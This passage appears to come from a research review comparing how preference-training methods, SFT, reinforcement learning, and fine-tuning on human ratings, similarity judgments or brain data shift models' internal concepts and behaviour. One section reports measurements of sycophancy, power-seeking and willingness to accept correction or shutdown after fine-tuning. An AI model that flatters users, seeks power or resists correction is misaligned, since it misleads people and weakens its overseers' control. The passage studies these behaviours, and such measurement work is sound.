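KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected answers easier to separate in all three models. PPO and SimPO had almost no effect on this separation. DPO and ORPO made the answers harder to separate in Llama and Qwen, by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points, but had no effect in SmolLM3. With 10,000 pairs, sampling error is well under 1 point, so the differences are real for these trained models. Retraining with a different random seed might still give different results.

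The probe measures how well a model distinguishes answers that an AI judge rated better from those it rated worse. This distinction is very different from a concept like harassment. Subtracting one answer's hidden state from the other's also cancels any shift that affects both equally. The study can therefore detect whether a distinction has become clearer or fainter, but not whether its boundary has moved.

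### Doubts about the explanations

Sinha and colleagues use each method's formula to explain its results, but they worked out these explanations after seeing the results, and some don't fit the experiment. For example, they attribute KTO's success to loss aversion, which means it can penalize bad answers more heavily than it rewards good ones. But in their runs, they gave good and bad answers the same weight.

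Differences in the test data are another possible explanation. The researchers took the pairs for each probe from the version of UltraFeedback that matched the training method. KTO's version consists of separately labelled answers, so its probe may have had an easier test. With KTO, the probe's error rate on Llama fell from 15.6% to 4.2%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, where another AI grades answer quality, barely changed (6.33 before, 6.31 after). Running the probe for the untrained Llama on KTO's data would show how much of the gain comes from the test. This explanation is weaker for GRPO, because PPO used the same version of the dataset and showed no gain.

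The paper attributes the DPO and ORPO results to training directly on the difference in log probability between two answers. SimPO also trains this way, and like DPO and ORPO it uses a fixed dataset, but it left the probe's accuracy unchanged.

They also used crosscoders, which learn shared features for two models, and concluded that DPO rotated features while ORPO weakened them. This evidence is poor. About 95% of the crosscoders' features were never active. They also classified each feature by the trained model's share of its total vector length. In 17 of the 18 runs, they counted any feature with a share above 0.5 as exclusive to the trained model, even if it was only slightly stronger there than in the original. The crosscoder for ORPO took input from Llama's layers 24 to 26, while the one for DPO took input from layers 12 to 14, so the choice of layers could explain the apparent difference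 between methods.

The sparse autoencoders, which serve the same purpose but analyze one model at a time, have similar problems. The paper describes dictionaries of 4,096 features but tracks a feature numbered 15,132, and it reports that ORPO lowered a feature's median activation by 400%. Only the study's probe results are worth keeping.

### ORPO and the broken Llama

ORPO badly damaged Llama, and the weaker separation there may just be a result of that damage. Comparing answer quality with probe accuracy helps to test this.

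| Method and model | MT-Bench, before → after | Probe accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, Llama | 6.33 → 2.12 | 0.844 → 0.786 |
| ORPO, Qwen | 7.35 → 5.41 | 0.890 → 0.854 |
| ORPO, SmolLM3 | 4.84 → 4.70 | 0.766 → 0.769 |
| DPO, Llama | 6.33 → 6.45 | 0.844 → 0.803 |
| DPO, Qwen | 7.35 → 7.39 | 0.890 → 0.847 |

ORPO reduced separation only in the two models whose answers also got much worse, and separation fell further in the model it damaged more. This is consistent with general damage to the models. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which may have caused the damage, so the result shouldn't count against ORPO's formula.

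Both models answered at least as well after DPO as before, so general damage can't explain the DPO results. They are therefore the better evidence that preference training can blur an internal distinction without hurting a model's answers. Still, it is strange that training a model to favor the preferred answers made them harder to tell apart from the others in its hidden states. One possible explanation is that DPO only has to change the output probabilities, which it can do without keeping the distinction along a single direction in those states.

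### Chat models adapted to mathematics and code

Elcock and colleagues trained all the weights of four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems or programming tasks. With SFT, the model imitated reference solutions. With RLVR, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, a program scored them, and GRPO reinforced those that scored above the group's average. No person judged the answers, so the experiment shows what happens to existing behavior during unrelated training, not what human feedback does.

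The researchers tested each model on 15 kinds of behavior, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they're wrong) and stated willingness to accept correction. They averaged the results over the two tasks, which gave 60 comparisons with the starting models.

| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, ignoring direction | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
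| Clearly shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent to the start, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

The drift under SFT included both improvements and declines, with 28 of the 60 measures improving and 30 getting worse. The largest changes were a fall of 26 points and a rise of 18. All three clear shifts under RLVR occurred in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but invented facts more often.

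The comparison isn't quite fair to SFT, which had two to four times RLVR's learning rate and more than twice as many update steps. The researchers also trained each combination of model, method and task only once. A threefold difference across 60 measures is still unlikely to be chance, but part of it may come from SFT's higher learning rate and extra steps.

### Seven concept directions

Elcock and colleagues then checked whether the hidden states had changed too. They chose seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each one, they subtracted the average hidden states of two contrasting groups of examples, as Du and colleagues had done for truth, at the layer that best separated the groups. Their measure of change is the ratio

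distance between the two averages after training / distance before training.

A ratio below 1 means the two groups have moved closer together. SFT brought the groups closer for several concepts, especially refusal and power-seeking, while the distances for stereotypes and coordination stayed fairly stable. RLVR left the distances mostly unchanged.

The ratio can't show whether a boundary moved, and despite the name "concept direction", it doesn't measure a change of direction. In the earlier example of four messages on a line, moving A2 across the boundary shrinks the distance between the harmless and harassing averages from 3 to 2.25, a ratio of 0.75. Shrinking the whole line by a quarter gives the same ratio without moving any message across the boundary. Rotating the direction by 90 degrees gives a ratio of 1, the same as if nothing had changed.

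It did track behavior closely. Across trained models and checkpoints, the researchers correlated the change in each distance with the change in the matching behavior:

| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
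| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

Elcock and colleagues suggest that the signs for power-seeking and sycophancy may be negative because the direction represents the absence of the behavior, or because the behavioral score runs the opposite way. The first explanation can't be right, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever one you subtract from the other.

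The second may explain some of the signs but not all of them. If a positive behavioral change always means improvement, then behavior improved with compression for power-seeking and sycophancy and worsened for the other five concepts. If the scores are raw rates, where lower is better for every concept except refusal and self-awareness, then behavior improved with compression for stereotypes, corrigibility and coordination instead. Either way, developers can take a shrinking distance as a warning that a behavior has changed, but they would have to work out separately for each concept whether it had become better or worse.

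The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Their widths imply about 20 data points per concept, but the points come from only four starting models. Checkpoints from the same training run also resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 20 separate models would.

### When behavior recovers and hidden states don't

Some behaviors, including sycophancy, changed early in SFT and then moved partway back. Instruction-following in Qwen 2.5 3B kept getting worse during mathematics training, from 7.4 points below its starting score at the first checkpoint to 11.8 points below at the last. The hidden states kept moving further from where they started, even while behavior was recovering.

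A model can do this because its answer to a question depends on only some of the directions in hidden-state space. Suppose the first of two coordinates determines whether the model gives in to a user's false claim, and the second has no effect on that answer:

| Stage | Hidden state | Coordinate that affects the answer | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Early in SFT | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
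| Late in SFT | (1.8, 3) | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The coordinate that affects the answer is almost back to its original value, while the hidden state as a whole is farther from its own than at any earlier point. Elcock and colleagues suggest, but didn't test directly, that early updates disturb many behaviors at once and later ones become more specific to the task. A model whose behavior has recovered on the tests could still behave differently on inputs the tests didn't cover.

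### Measured effects of KL penalties

Elcock and colleagues also repeated SFT on two of the models with increasingly strong KL penalties, and compared 112 detailed measures with their values at the starting point.

| KL coefficient | Average shift | Clearly shifted | Equivalent to the start | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
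| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 roughly halved the drift, while 0.05 made little difference. The penalty reduces good and bad changes alike, because it depends only on how far the model's output probabilities have moved. If SFT brought a model's idea of harassment closer to people's, the penalty would reduce that improvement too.

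The penalty applies only to outputs, yet the hidden states also stayed closer to the original. In Qwen 2.5 3B trained on mathematics, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.92 with higher coefficients. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have nearly the same output probabilities and very different hidden states, but this doesn't seem to happen when a model starts as a copy of its reference and changes gradually. The evidence is thin because it rests on a few concepts and a measure that ignores rotation.

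A KL penalty matters much less in reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with GRPO, once with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and once with no penalty. The models learned the new task and kept their old abilities about equally well with or without the penalty, except when Llama was trained on instruction-following. Elcock and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.005 in their RLVR runs. Coefficients aren't directly comparable across methods, because each one weights the penalty against a different loss, but such a weak penalty is unlikely to be the main reason those models drifted so little.

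DPO's β should also control drift, since a larger β keeps the optimal model closer to its reference. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter base models with 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. Mistral's average score on a few logic questions was above zero only for some values near 0.01, and near the edges of that range the random seed could change its sign. Qwen's scores changed smoothly with β.

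In a second experiment, Mistral did worse on logic after 200 steps at a β of 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01 than after only 200 steps at 0.01 (−0.12 against +0.29, averaged over five runs). Pollanen concludes that strong preference pressure does lasting damage, but assumes that a larger β means more pressure, when in the standard derivation it means less. The first model also trained for twice as long, which alone might explain the result. A control with 400 steps at 0.01 would test this. Pollanen used only two to four test questions per skill and examined only the model's outputs. The results are best read as a reason not to rely on any single DPO run, including those in the comparison of six methods.

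### Why SFT moves a model further

The best-supported explanation for the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning is that they use training answers from different sources. SFT usually trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, known as on-policy data.

When a model chooses among a fixed set of answers and gives the target answer with probability *p*, each SFT example raises the score of that answer in proportion to 1 − *p*. Basic reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the target answer and 0 for any other, raises the score on average in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), because the model has to produce the answer before it can receive the reward.

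| Probability of the target answer | Push from SFT | Average push from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

SFT therefore pushes the model hardest toward answers it is unlikely to give, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does fairly often. Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its starting point, but has difficulty teaching it an answer it almost never gives.

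Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the data used for SFT. Training on correct answers that the starting model had generated once wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but training on fresh answers that the current model generated at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. They also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more training. So if Elcock and colleagues had matched the learning rates, their SFT models would probably have drifted less, but they might also have learned less.

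The training objective also affects how much old behavior a model loses. SFT minimizes the KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one, which penalizes the model for missing any of the ideal answers. Reinforcement learning minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which penalizes the model for giving answers that the ideal model wouldn't. Researchers usually expect reinforcement learning to lose more old behavior, and Chen and colleagues found this in a simulation where the model was a single bell curve. To reach 90% overlap with the new target, SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behavior and reinforcement learning lost 0.70. When the model had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, SFT lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing, because it could move the second curve without moving the first. The second simulation is probably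 closer to a language model, which has many kinds of behavior.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that forgetting depends on how far a model's outputs move on the new task and not on the algorithm itself. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this distance accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting across several kinds of SFT and reinforcement learning. This fits the results on penalties, because a penalty helps SFT, which otherwise moves the outputs far, whereas reinforcement learning keeps them close anyway. *RL's Razor* acknowledges that nobody has explained what happens inside a model when a large move on one task disrupts another.

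### Internal features after SFT and reinforcement learning

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models. They trained Qwen3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same data, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after SFT, but only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise found that training only on mathematics hurt other abilities under SFT but not under reinforcement learning.

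In the crosscoders, the original and trained models shared most features under both methods. SFT quickly added many features specific to the trained model, while reinforcement learning added fewer and changed them gradually. The exact numbers are doubtful because Shi and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which can make shared features look specific to one model. Their interventions are more convincing. They took questions that the original model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right, and looked for features that were more active in the trained model. Switching these features off made the trained model worse, and strengthening them in the original model made it better. Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning therefore came from greater use of features the model already had.

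*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed dictionary of features throughout training and reports that, of all the features active at the start or end of training, about 28% were active at only one of those points. If the same number of features were active at each point, only about 17% of the original ones became inactive. The dictionary failed to capture about half the variance in the hidden states, so it may have missed other changes. Drift was more than four times as large near the output as in the early layers.

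Tang and colleagues found smaller and more selective changes when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 arithmetic word problems with GRPO. Most of the 18 concepts they followed, such as units of measurement, kept nearly the same region of hidden-state space. The clearest exception was the concept of a minute, whose region in the last layer narrowed from 0.711 to 0.594. One unusual sentence could account for that change, because a region's width depends only on the example furthest from its center.

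### Distance from the start and distance from people

All these experiments compare a model's categories with its own earlier ones rather than with people's. A model that drifts further from its earlier state can still end up closer to people. Suppose people start to call repeated messages harassment at the fifth message, and a model does so at the third. If SFT moves the model's boundary to 4.5 and reinforcement learning moves it to 3.2, SFT has caused more than seven times as much drift but has also brought the model much closer to people. Comparing the checkpoints that Elcock and colleagues already test with human judgments of borderline messages would show whether SFT moves the model's categories toward people's or away from them.

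It is also unclear how far the results apply to much larger models. The main comparisons, including those by Shi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues warn that the patterns they found may not hold at 70 billion parameters or more, and *RL's Razor* describes the link between output distance and forgetting as unknown at the scale of leading models. The on-policy explanation doesn't depend on a model's size, so the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning seems likely to persist. There is much less reason to expect the ranking of the six preference methods to hold for large models, since it already differs among three small ones.

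## Fine-tuning directly on human ratings and similarity judgments

Feedback fine-tuning usually targets a model's answers, so any change in its categories is a side effect. Some researchers have instead trained models to match people's ratings of words, their judgments of which images are alike, or their brain activity. In vision models, this training can bring the internal representation much closer to people's. The closest equivalent for a language model also produced a large change, but the researchers could measure it only in the model's answers.

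### Ratings of the senses and the body

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of how strongly people experience a concept through their senses or bodily actions. The English ratings run from 0 to 5 and cover six senses and five parts of the body. "Shouter", for example, scores high on hearing and on actions of the mouth. They call GPT-4o-mini the base model, but it was already a finished chat model.

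The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 2,358 English words, with 11 ratings each. They fine-tuned another on the Dutch translations of those words, which had ratings only for the six senses. They then asked each copy to rate 1,572 other words, treated each word's ratings as a point in space, and used RSA to compare the arrangement of these points with the arrangement based on human ratings.

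| Training data | Agreement on English words | Agreement on Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

The transfer between languages suggests that the model learned more than a list of English words and numbers. None of the test words or their translations appeared in training. The English column understates the transfer because that test includes the five body scales, which were not in the Dutch-trained copy's training data. Even on those scales alone, that copy's agreement with people rose from 0.105 to 0.345.

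The ratings themselves also became much more accurate. Wu and colleagues scored each word by 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between the model's 11 ratings and people's. The average score rose from 0.16 to 0.41 with English training. If the errors are spread evenly, the error on each scale fell from roughly 1.6 points to 0.4.

These gains may have little to do with the model's concepts. Wu and colleagues describe a reorganization of the model's semantic space, but they built every "representation" from the model's numerical answers, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o-mini's hidden states. Before training, the model's vision ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. A model that can describe an apple surely has some information about which things people can see, so it may have misinterpreted what the scale measured. Putting a few dozen rated words in the prompt would test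 this. If that raised agreement nearly as much as training did, then training mainly taught the model the task.

The researchers' evidence for reorganization is that the words with the largest errors changed. When they ranked words by error size, the ranking after English training had almost no correlation with the original (−0.047). They infer that training corrected the worst errors most. But if most of the original error came from misreading the scale, training could remove that error from every word, and the small errors left over would fall in a new order.

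### Questions instead of ratings

A third copy of GPT-4o-mini, trained on 800 multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge, barely improved. Its average score stayed at 0.16, and on 5 of the 11 scales it did no better than the original model. Its ranking of errors correlated at 0.656 with the original model's, so it mostly went wrong on the same words.

Both kinds of training were about the senses, so practice with the topic doesn't seem to be enough. This is probably because the two forms of feedback constrain different things. Each rating fixes the position of one word on one scale, so the distances between words follow directly from the training targets. A multiple-choice question only requires the right letter to become more probable than the others, which can happen without changing how strongly the model associates "apple" with sight or touch. A preference between two chat answers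 constrains concepts even less directly, because it applies to the whole answer and rarely isolates one concept.

The comparison has a serious confound, though. The English-trained copy had 25,938 examples, 32 times as many as the copy trained on questions. A choice among four options also carries at most 2 bits, so the 800 questions carry at most 1,600 bits, while the English ratings could carry about 67,000 bits even if people had used only whole numbers. The test also used exactly the same prompt as the rating training.

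The number of examples may not be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 2,000 human ratings substantially improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn words. A better-controlled experiment would turn the same ratings into multiple-choice questions, such as which sense people use most to experience thunder, and compare training on equal numbers of ratings and questions. Until then, the study suggests that the form of feedback matters but can't show how much.

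### What vision models were missing

Researchers have gone further with image models, whose hidden states they can read and train. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested many such models on the odd-one-out choices from THINGS. In each set of three images, the two with the most similar hidden states counted as the model's pair, and the third as its odd one out.

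How accurately a model classified images from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, had almost no relation to how often it agreed with the human choices (a correlation of 0.099). Model size and architecture also made almost no difference. The training data and objective mattered much more, and models trained on images with captions agreed with people more often than those trained on ImageNet alone.

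Much of the missing structure was already in the hidden states. Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied each hidden state by a matrix *W*, which they fitted to make the human choices as probable as possible. This substantially raised agreement with human judgments on new images and on two other datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen. A matrix can stretch the directions that people care about and shrink the others, such as the large, irrelevant coordinate that placed a lion closer to a taxi than to a tiger in the earlier example.

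A good fit after such a transformation is weaker evidence than a good fit without one. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), which also fits models to odd-one-out judgments, warns that the best-fitting model isn't always the right one.

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that a naive version of the transformation greatly changed the relations between very similar images and made the models worse at other tasks. They avoided this by changing the broad arrangement of categories while preserving the relations between similar images.

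Training signals other than human judgments can also produce human-like similarities. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports on networks that learned to sort images into 2 to 64 broad classes, which were derived from other networks' representations or from raw pixels. These networks matched the human similarity judgments better than any other model in the comparison. A broad label rewards a network for grouping dogs with other animals, whereas breed labels mostly reward it for telling dogs apart.

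### How AligNet spreads a small set of judgments

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) introduces AligNet, the largest experiment of this kind, which was designed to give image models the broad structure they lacked. THINGS covers only 1,854 objects, so the researchers used it to train a teacher model, which then produced judgments about many more images.

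The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with captions. The researchers left its weights alone and fitted a transformation *Wx* + *b* of its hidden state *x*, minimizing

average KL(human choice probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities) + λ‖*W* − *cI*‖²,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *c* is the average of the numbers on the diagonal of *W*. The second term keeps the transformation close to a uniform resizing, which would leave every image's nearest neighbors unchanged. The teacher's agreement with human choices rose from 44% to 62%, close to the human limit of about 67%.

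The first term uses probabilities so that the teacher can learn how divided people are. Given a knife, a table and a candelabra, people may reasonably disagree about the odd one out, and a single recorded choice would not show that. But few triplets in THINGS have answers from several people, so the researchers estimated the probabilities with a statistical model of all the choices.

Next, they ran the 1.28 million ImageNet training images through the teacher and clustered them. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability for each possible pair.

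Finally, they trained other image models, the students, to give the same probabilities. The loss for a student is

average KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ is the student's weights and θ₀ is their values before this training. In RLHF, the KL divergence holds a model near its starting point. Here it pulls the student toward the teacher, and the second term does the holding, by penalizing changes to the weights. The student's probabilities come directly from the similarities between its hidden states, so the training acts on the representation itself.

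### Broad categories and fine distinctions

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, using triplets of images. Coarse triplets contained images from three different categories, and fine triplets contained three images from the same category. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's score is how often it matched their majority choice. Random guessing would score 33%.

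A 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues with the same title includes a control in which the students learned from the original teacher, which had not been fitted to human choices. The ViT models below learned from ImageNet labels, SigLIP from captions, and the DINO models from images alone.

| Student | Coarse: before | Coarse: original teacher | Coarse: human-fitted teacher | Fine: before | Fine: original teacher | Fine: human-fitted teacher |
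|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36% | 56% | 68% | 46% | 57% | 60% |
| ViT-L | 35% | 58% | 69% | 41% | 57% | 60% |
| SigLIP-B | 47% | 52% | 68% | 53% | 57% | 61% |
| DINOv1 | 52% | 56% | 66% | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 69% | 58% | 55% | 62% |

Imitating a stronger model without any human judgments accounts for nearly two thirds of ViT-B's gain on coarse triplets. DINOv2 got worse with the original teacher but better with the one fitted to human judgments. Across these five students, fitting the teacher to human judgments added 10 to 19 points on coarse triplets but only 2 to 7 on fine ones. That makes sense, because the THINGS choices compare different kinds of object and contain little information about differences between, say, two dogs.

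The students' coarse scores are higher than the 62% rate at which one person agrees with the other four. A majority choice leaves out individual quirks, so a model can match it more often than a typical participant does. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the students understand the images better than people do.

A third set of triplets tested class boundaries, with two images from one class and one from another. Most models scored between 82% and 94% before AligNet training, and all scored 93% to 94% afterwards, so the best base models had little left to learn about these boundaries. But the images came from classes already labelled in ImageNet, so this test doesn't show where a model would place a disputed case.

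The hidden states changed much as Thériault and colleagues' small network did after corrective feedback. Images from the same broad category generally moved closer together, and images from different categories moved apart. In one model, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar colors and textures, but moved toward other animals.

AligNet also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. Before training, a model's uncertainty about coarse triplets hardly predicted how long people took to answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. After training, the correlation was about 0.5 in the published text, but closer to 0.4 in the preprint's supplement. Response time is a rough measure of doubt, but the result suggests that training on probabilities can preserve some information about hard cases that a majority label would discard.

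### Gains on other tasks

A more human-like arrangement could help a model learn a new category from very few examples. If lizards are near other animals, one picture of a lizard is a better guide to what "animal" means. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple classifier to each model's hidden states with one labelled image per class. AligNet training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 model-dataset combinations, and DINOv2's accuracy at classifying pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

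However, students of the original teacher improved almost as much. Students of the human-fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, usually by a small margin. The preprint acknowledges that the few-shot gains come largely from the teacher and the method of imitation. The human judgments help consistently, but they account for only a small part of the headline gains.

The models also performed better under distribution shift, where the test data differs systematically from the training data. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then be tested on poodles. All the models improved on four tests of this kind. On one of them, some students did better than the teacher, which Muttenthaler and colleagues take as a sign that the human judgments matter more here. That is possible, but the students may also have done better because they keep knowledge from their own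 pretraining that the teacher lacks.

A model trained from random starting weights on only the AligNet triplets did as well as the pretrained models on two of the distribution-shift tests. But its accuracy on ImageNet with one example per class was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. Training on similarity judgments seems to teach a model broad categories well but fine detail poorly, so it works better as an addition to pretraining than as a replacement.

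### What the training can cost

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained DINOv1 and SigLIP directly on the THINGS choices under many settings, and accuracy on ImageNet with one example per class almost always fell below its starting level. These models also matched human choices less well than the AligNet versions did, apparently because they had overfitted to the 1,854 images. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand human judgments about a concept could cause the same problem, even if the judgments are good.

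AligNet avoids most but not all of this damage. SigLIP became slightly worse at recognizing blurred or noisy pictures and at recognizing objects in drawings and sculptures. DINOv1 became slightly worse at judging how similar two distorted image patches look. Other models improved on both kinds of test, so matching human judgments more closely doesn't necessarily cause these losses.

Fine-tuning on similarity judgments also cost models that predict brain activity from images some accuracy on average, although the change varied widely between participants. In *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026), tuning on a population's judgments raised the models' agreement with people by an average of 119% and made their predictions of brain activity 7.1% less accurate. With personalized tuning, the average changes were 190% and 9.2%. The gains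 and losses aren't directly comparable, because a small absolute gain is a large percentage when agreement starts low. But the result shows that two reasonable measures of human-likeness can move in opposite directions, and that a population's judgments are an imperfect substitute for one person's.

Tuning on human similarity judgments seems, on balance, to improve performance on other visual tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) cites a study in which tuned models became better at counting objects, finding images of a particular object and outlining parts of a picture. However, people's judgments of similarity depend on context and may vary between cultures, so a model trained on one pooled set of choices could lose distinctions that other people make. These tests would not reveal that loss.

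### Brain recordings as a training signal

Brain activity may also provide information about how people organize concepts. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, trained image models to arrange 150 kinds of object as they are arranged in fMRI recordings. Their method alternates between matching the two arrangements and adjusting the networks to make the arrangements more similar. They then tested the models on 50 other kinds of object.

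Agreement with the THINGS choices rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, a much smaller gain than AligNet's, which took SigLIP-B from 43.2% to 62.5%. The experiments used different models and amounts of data, and AligNet's teacher learned from the same kind of judgment as the test, which gave it an advantage. Brain recordings are also noisy. Still, training on them improved the model's arrangement of objects it had not seen during that training.

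The improvement was largest for broad categories. Chen and colleagues measured how much closer objects were to their own category than to others, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score rose from 0.144 to 0.239 for eight categories such as birds and clothing, and from 0.044 to 0.127 for three broader ones. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 20.5% when a model sorted things into living and nonliving after seeing one example of each. These concepts are broad groups of visible objects, so they are not abstract in the way that justice or harassment is, although Chen and colleagues call them abstract.

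The distance between the model and the brain also shrank during training, but this is weak evidence on its own because the network that processes the recordings was also learning and could account for some of the change. The improvement on THINGS is more convincing because it was measured with data from other people on a separate task. But the baseline is the model without brain training, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself rather than the brain data. AligNet's control with the original teacher shows how large such an effect can be.

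### The missing experiment on language models

No published study seems to do to a large language model's hidden states what AligNet does to an image model's. Developers of sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into points for search, have trained smaller networks on people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. But those networks don't hold conversations, so they can't show whether more human-like hidden states change an assistant's answers.

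The nearest case is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). They trained only small adapters, equal in size to 0.15% of the model's weights, and applied the loss only to the human responses. For participants not in the training data, fine-tuning lowered the average negative log-likelihood from 0.58 to 0.44, so the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual response rose from about 0.56 to 0.64.

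Centaur's hidden states also became better at predicting brain activity, although its training included no brain recordings. The gain was consistent across layers when people made repeated choices to earn rewards. When people read ordinary sentences, the correlation rose by an average of only 0.007, which was barely significant (*p* = 0.045). Standard benchmark scores stayed stable or improved, so training on human behavior doesn't have to damage a language model's other abilities.

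Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people's decisions, mostly in games and learning tasks, but didn't test whether its categories had moved closer to people's. You can't tell much about how a person would classify a message from their choice between two slot machines.

A language version of AligNet would be technically straightforward with an open model. Researchers could collect people's odd-one-out choices about messages, compute the model's probability of each choice from its hidden states, and train it to match people while a KL penalty limits changes to its answers on other topics. The AligNet preprint suggests that such training might help, because next-word prediction mostly teaches a model to tell likely words apart, not how they relate to unlikely ones. There may be little room for improvement on common words, since Linhardt and colleagues found that the hidden states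 of several base models already matched the majority choice about as often as individual people do.

Harassment would be a better test concept than lions or banjos. The researchers would also need people's yes-or-no judgments of whether messages are harassment, because triplets don't show where the concept's boundary is. They could then compare those judgments with the old and new probes and with the model's classifications of disputed messages. Training on obvious threats and pleasantries would change little, because the model can already classify them, so the result would depend heavily on which messages people were asked to judge.

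## Active learning and interactive feedback

In active learning, an algorithm uses the labels it already has to choose which case a person should label next. Human labels are expensive, so the aim is to learn more from each one. This could suit a concept like harassment, because labels on disputed messages give more information about the concept's boundary than labels on obvious threats. Active learning works very well when a concept has one sharp boundary and people label consistently. The gains are smaller and less reliable when people judge similarity or choose between chat answers.

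### Finding a cutoff among 1,000 messages

Suppose a researcher orders 1,000 messages from friendliest to most hostile and wants to find where harassment begins. The researcher asks a person about message 500. If the person calls it harassment, the cutoff is in the first half, and the next question is about message 250. Each answer halves the range. Ten questions are enough to find the cutoff, because it has 1,001 possible positions and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

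Choosing questions at random is much slower. After *m* random questions, the gap between the nearest harmless message and the nearest harassing one averages about 2,000/(*m* + 2) messages, or about 167 after 10 questions and 20 after 100.

Halving assumes that every answer is right, but people are least consistent near the cutoff, where all the questions soon fall. Suppose the true cutoff is *c* and a person calls message *i* harassment with probability σ((*i* − *c*)/50), where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. They then call a message 50 places past the cutoff harassment 73% of the time. If the cutoff is at 480, they call message 500 harmless 40% of the time, and that answer makes strict halving discard the half that contains the cutoff.

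A better algorithm keeps a probability for every possible cutoff and updates it after each answer. Once it reaches the doubtful zone, though, halving its error takes four times as many answers, just as it does with random questions. Estimating the cutoff with a standard error of 10 messages takes about 100 answers near the boundary, compared with about 500 answers to random questions. Choosing questions well therefore still reduces the number of answers needed, but only by a constant factor of five. The factor would be 50 if the doubtful zone were a tenth as wide.

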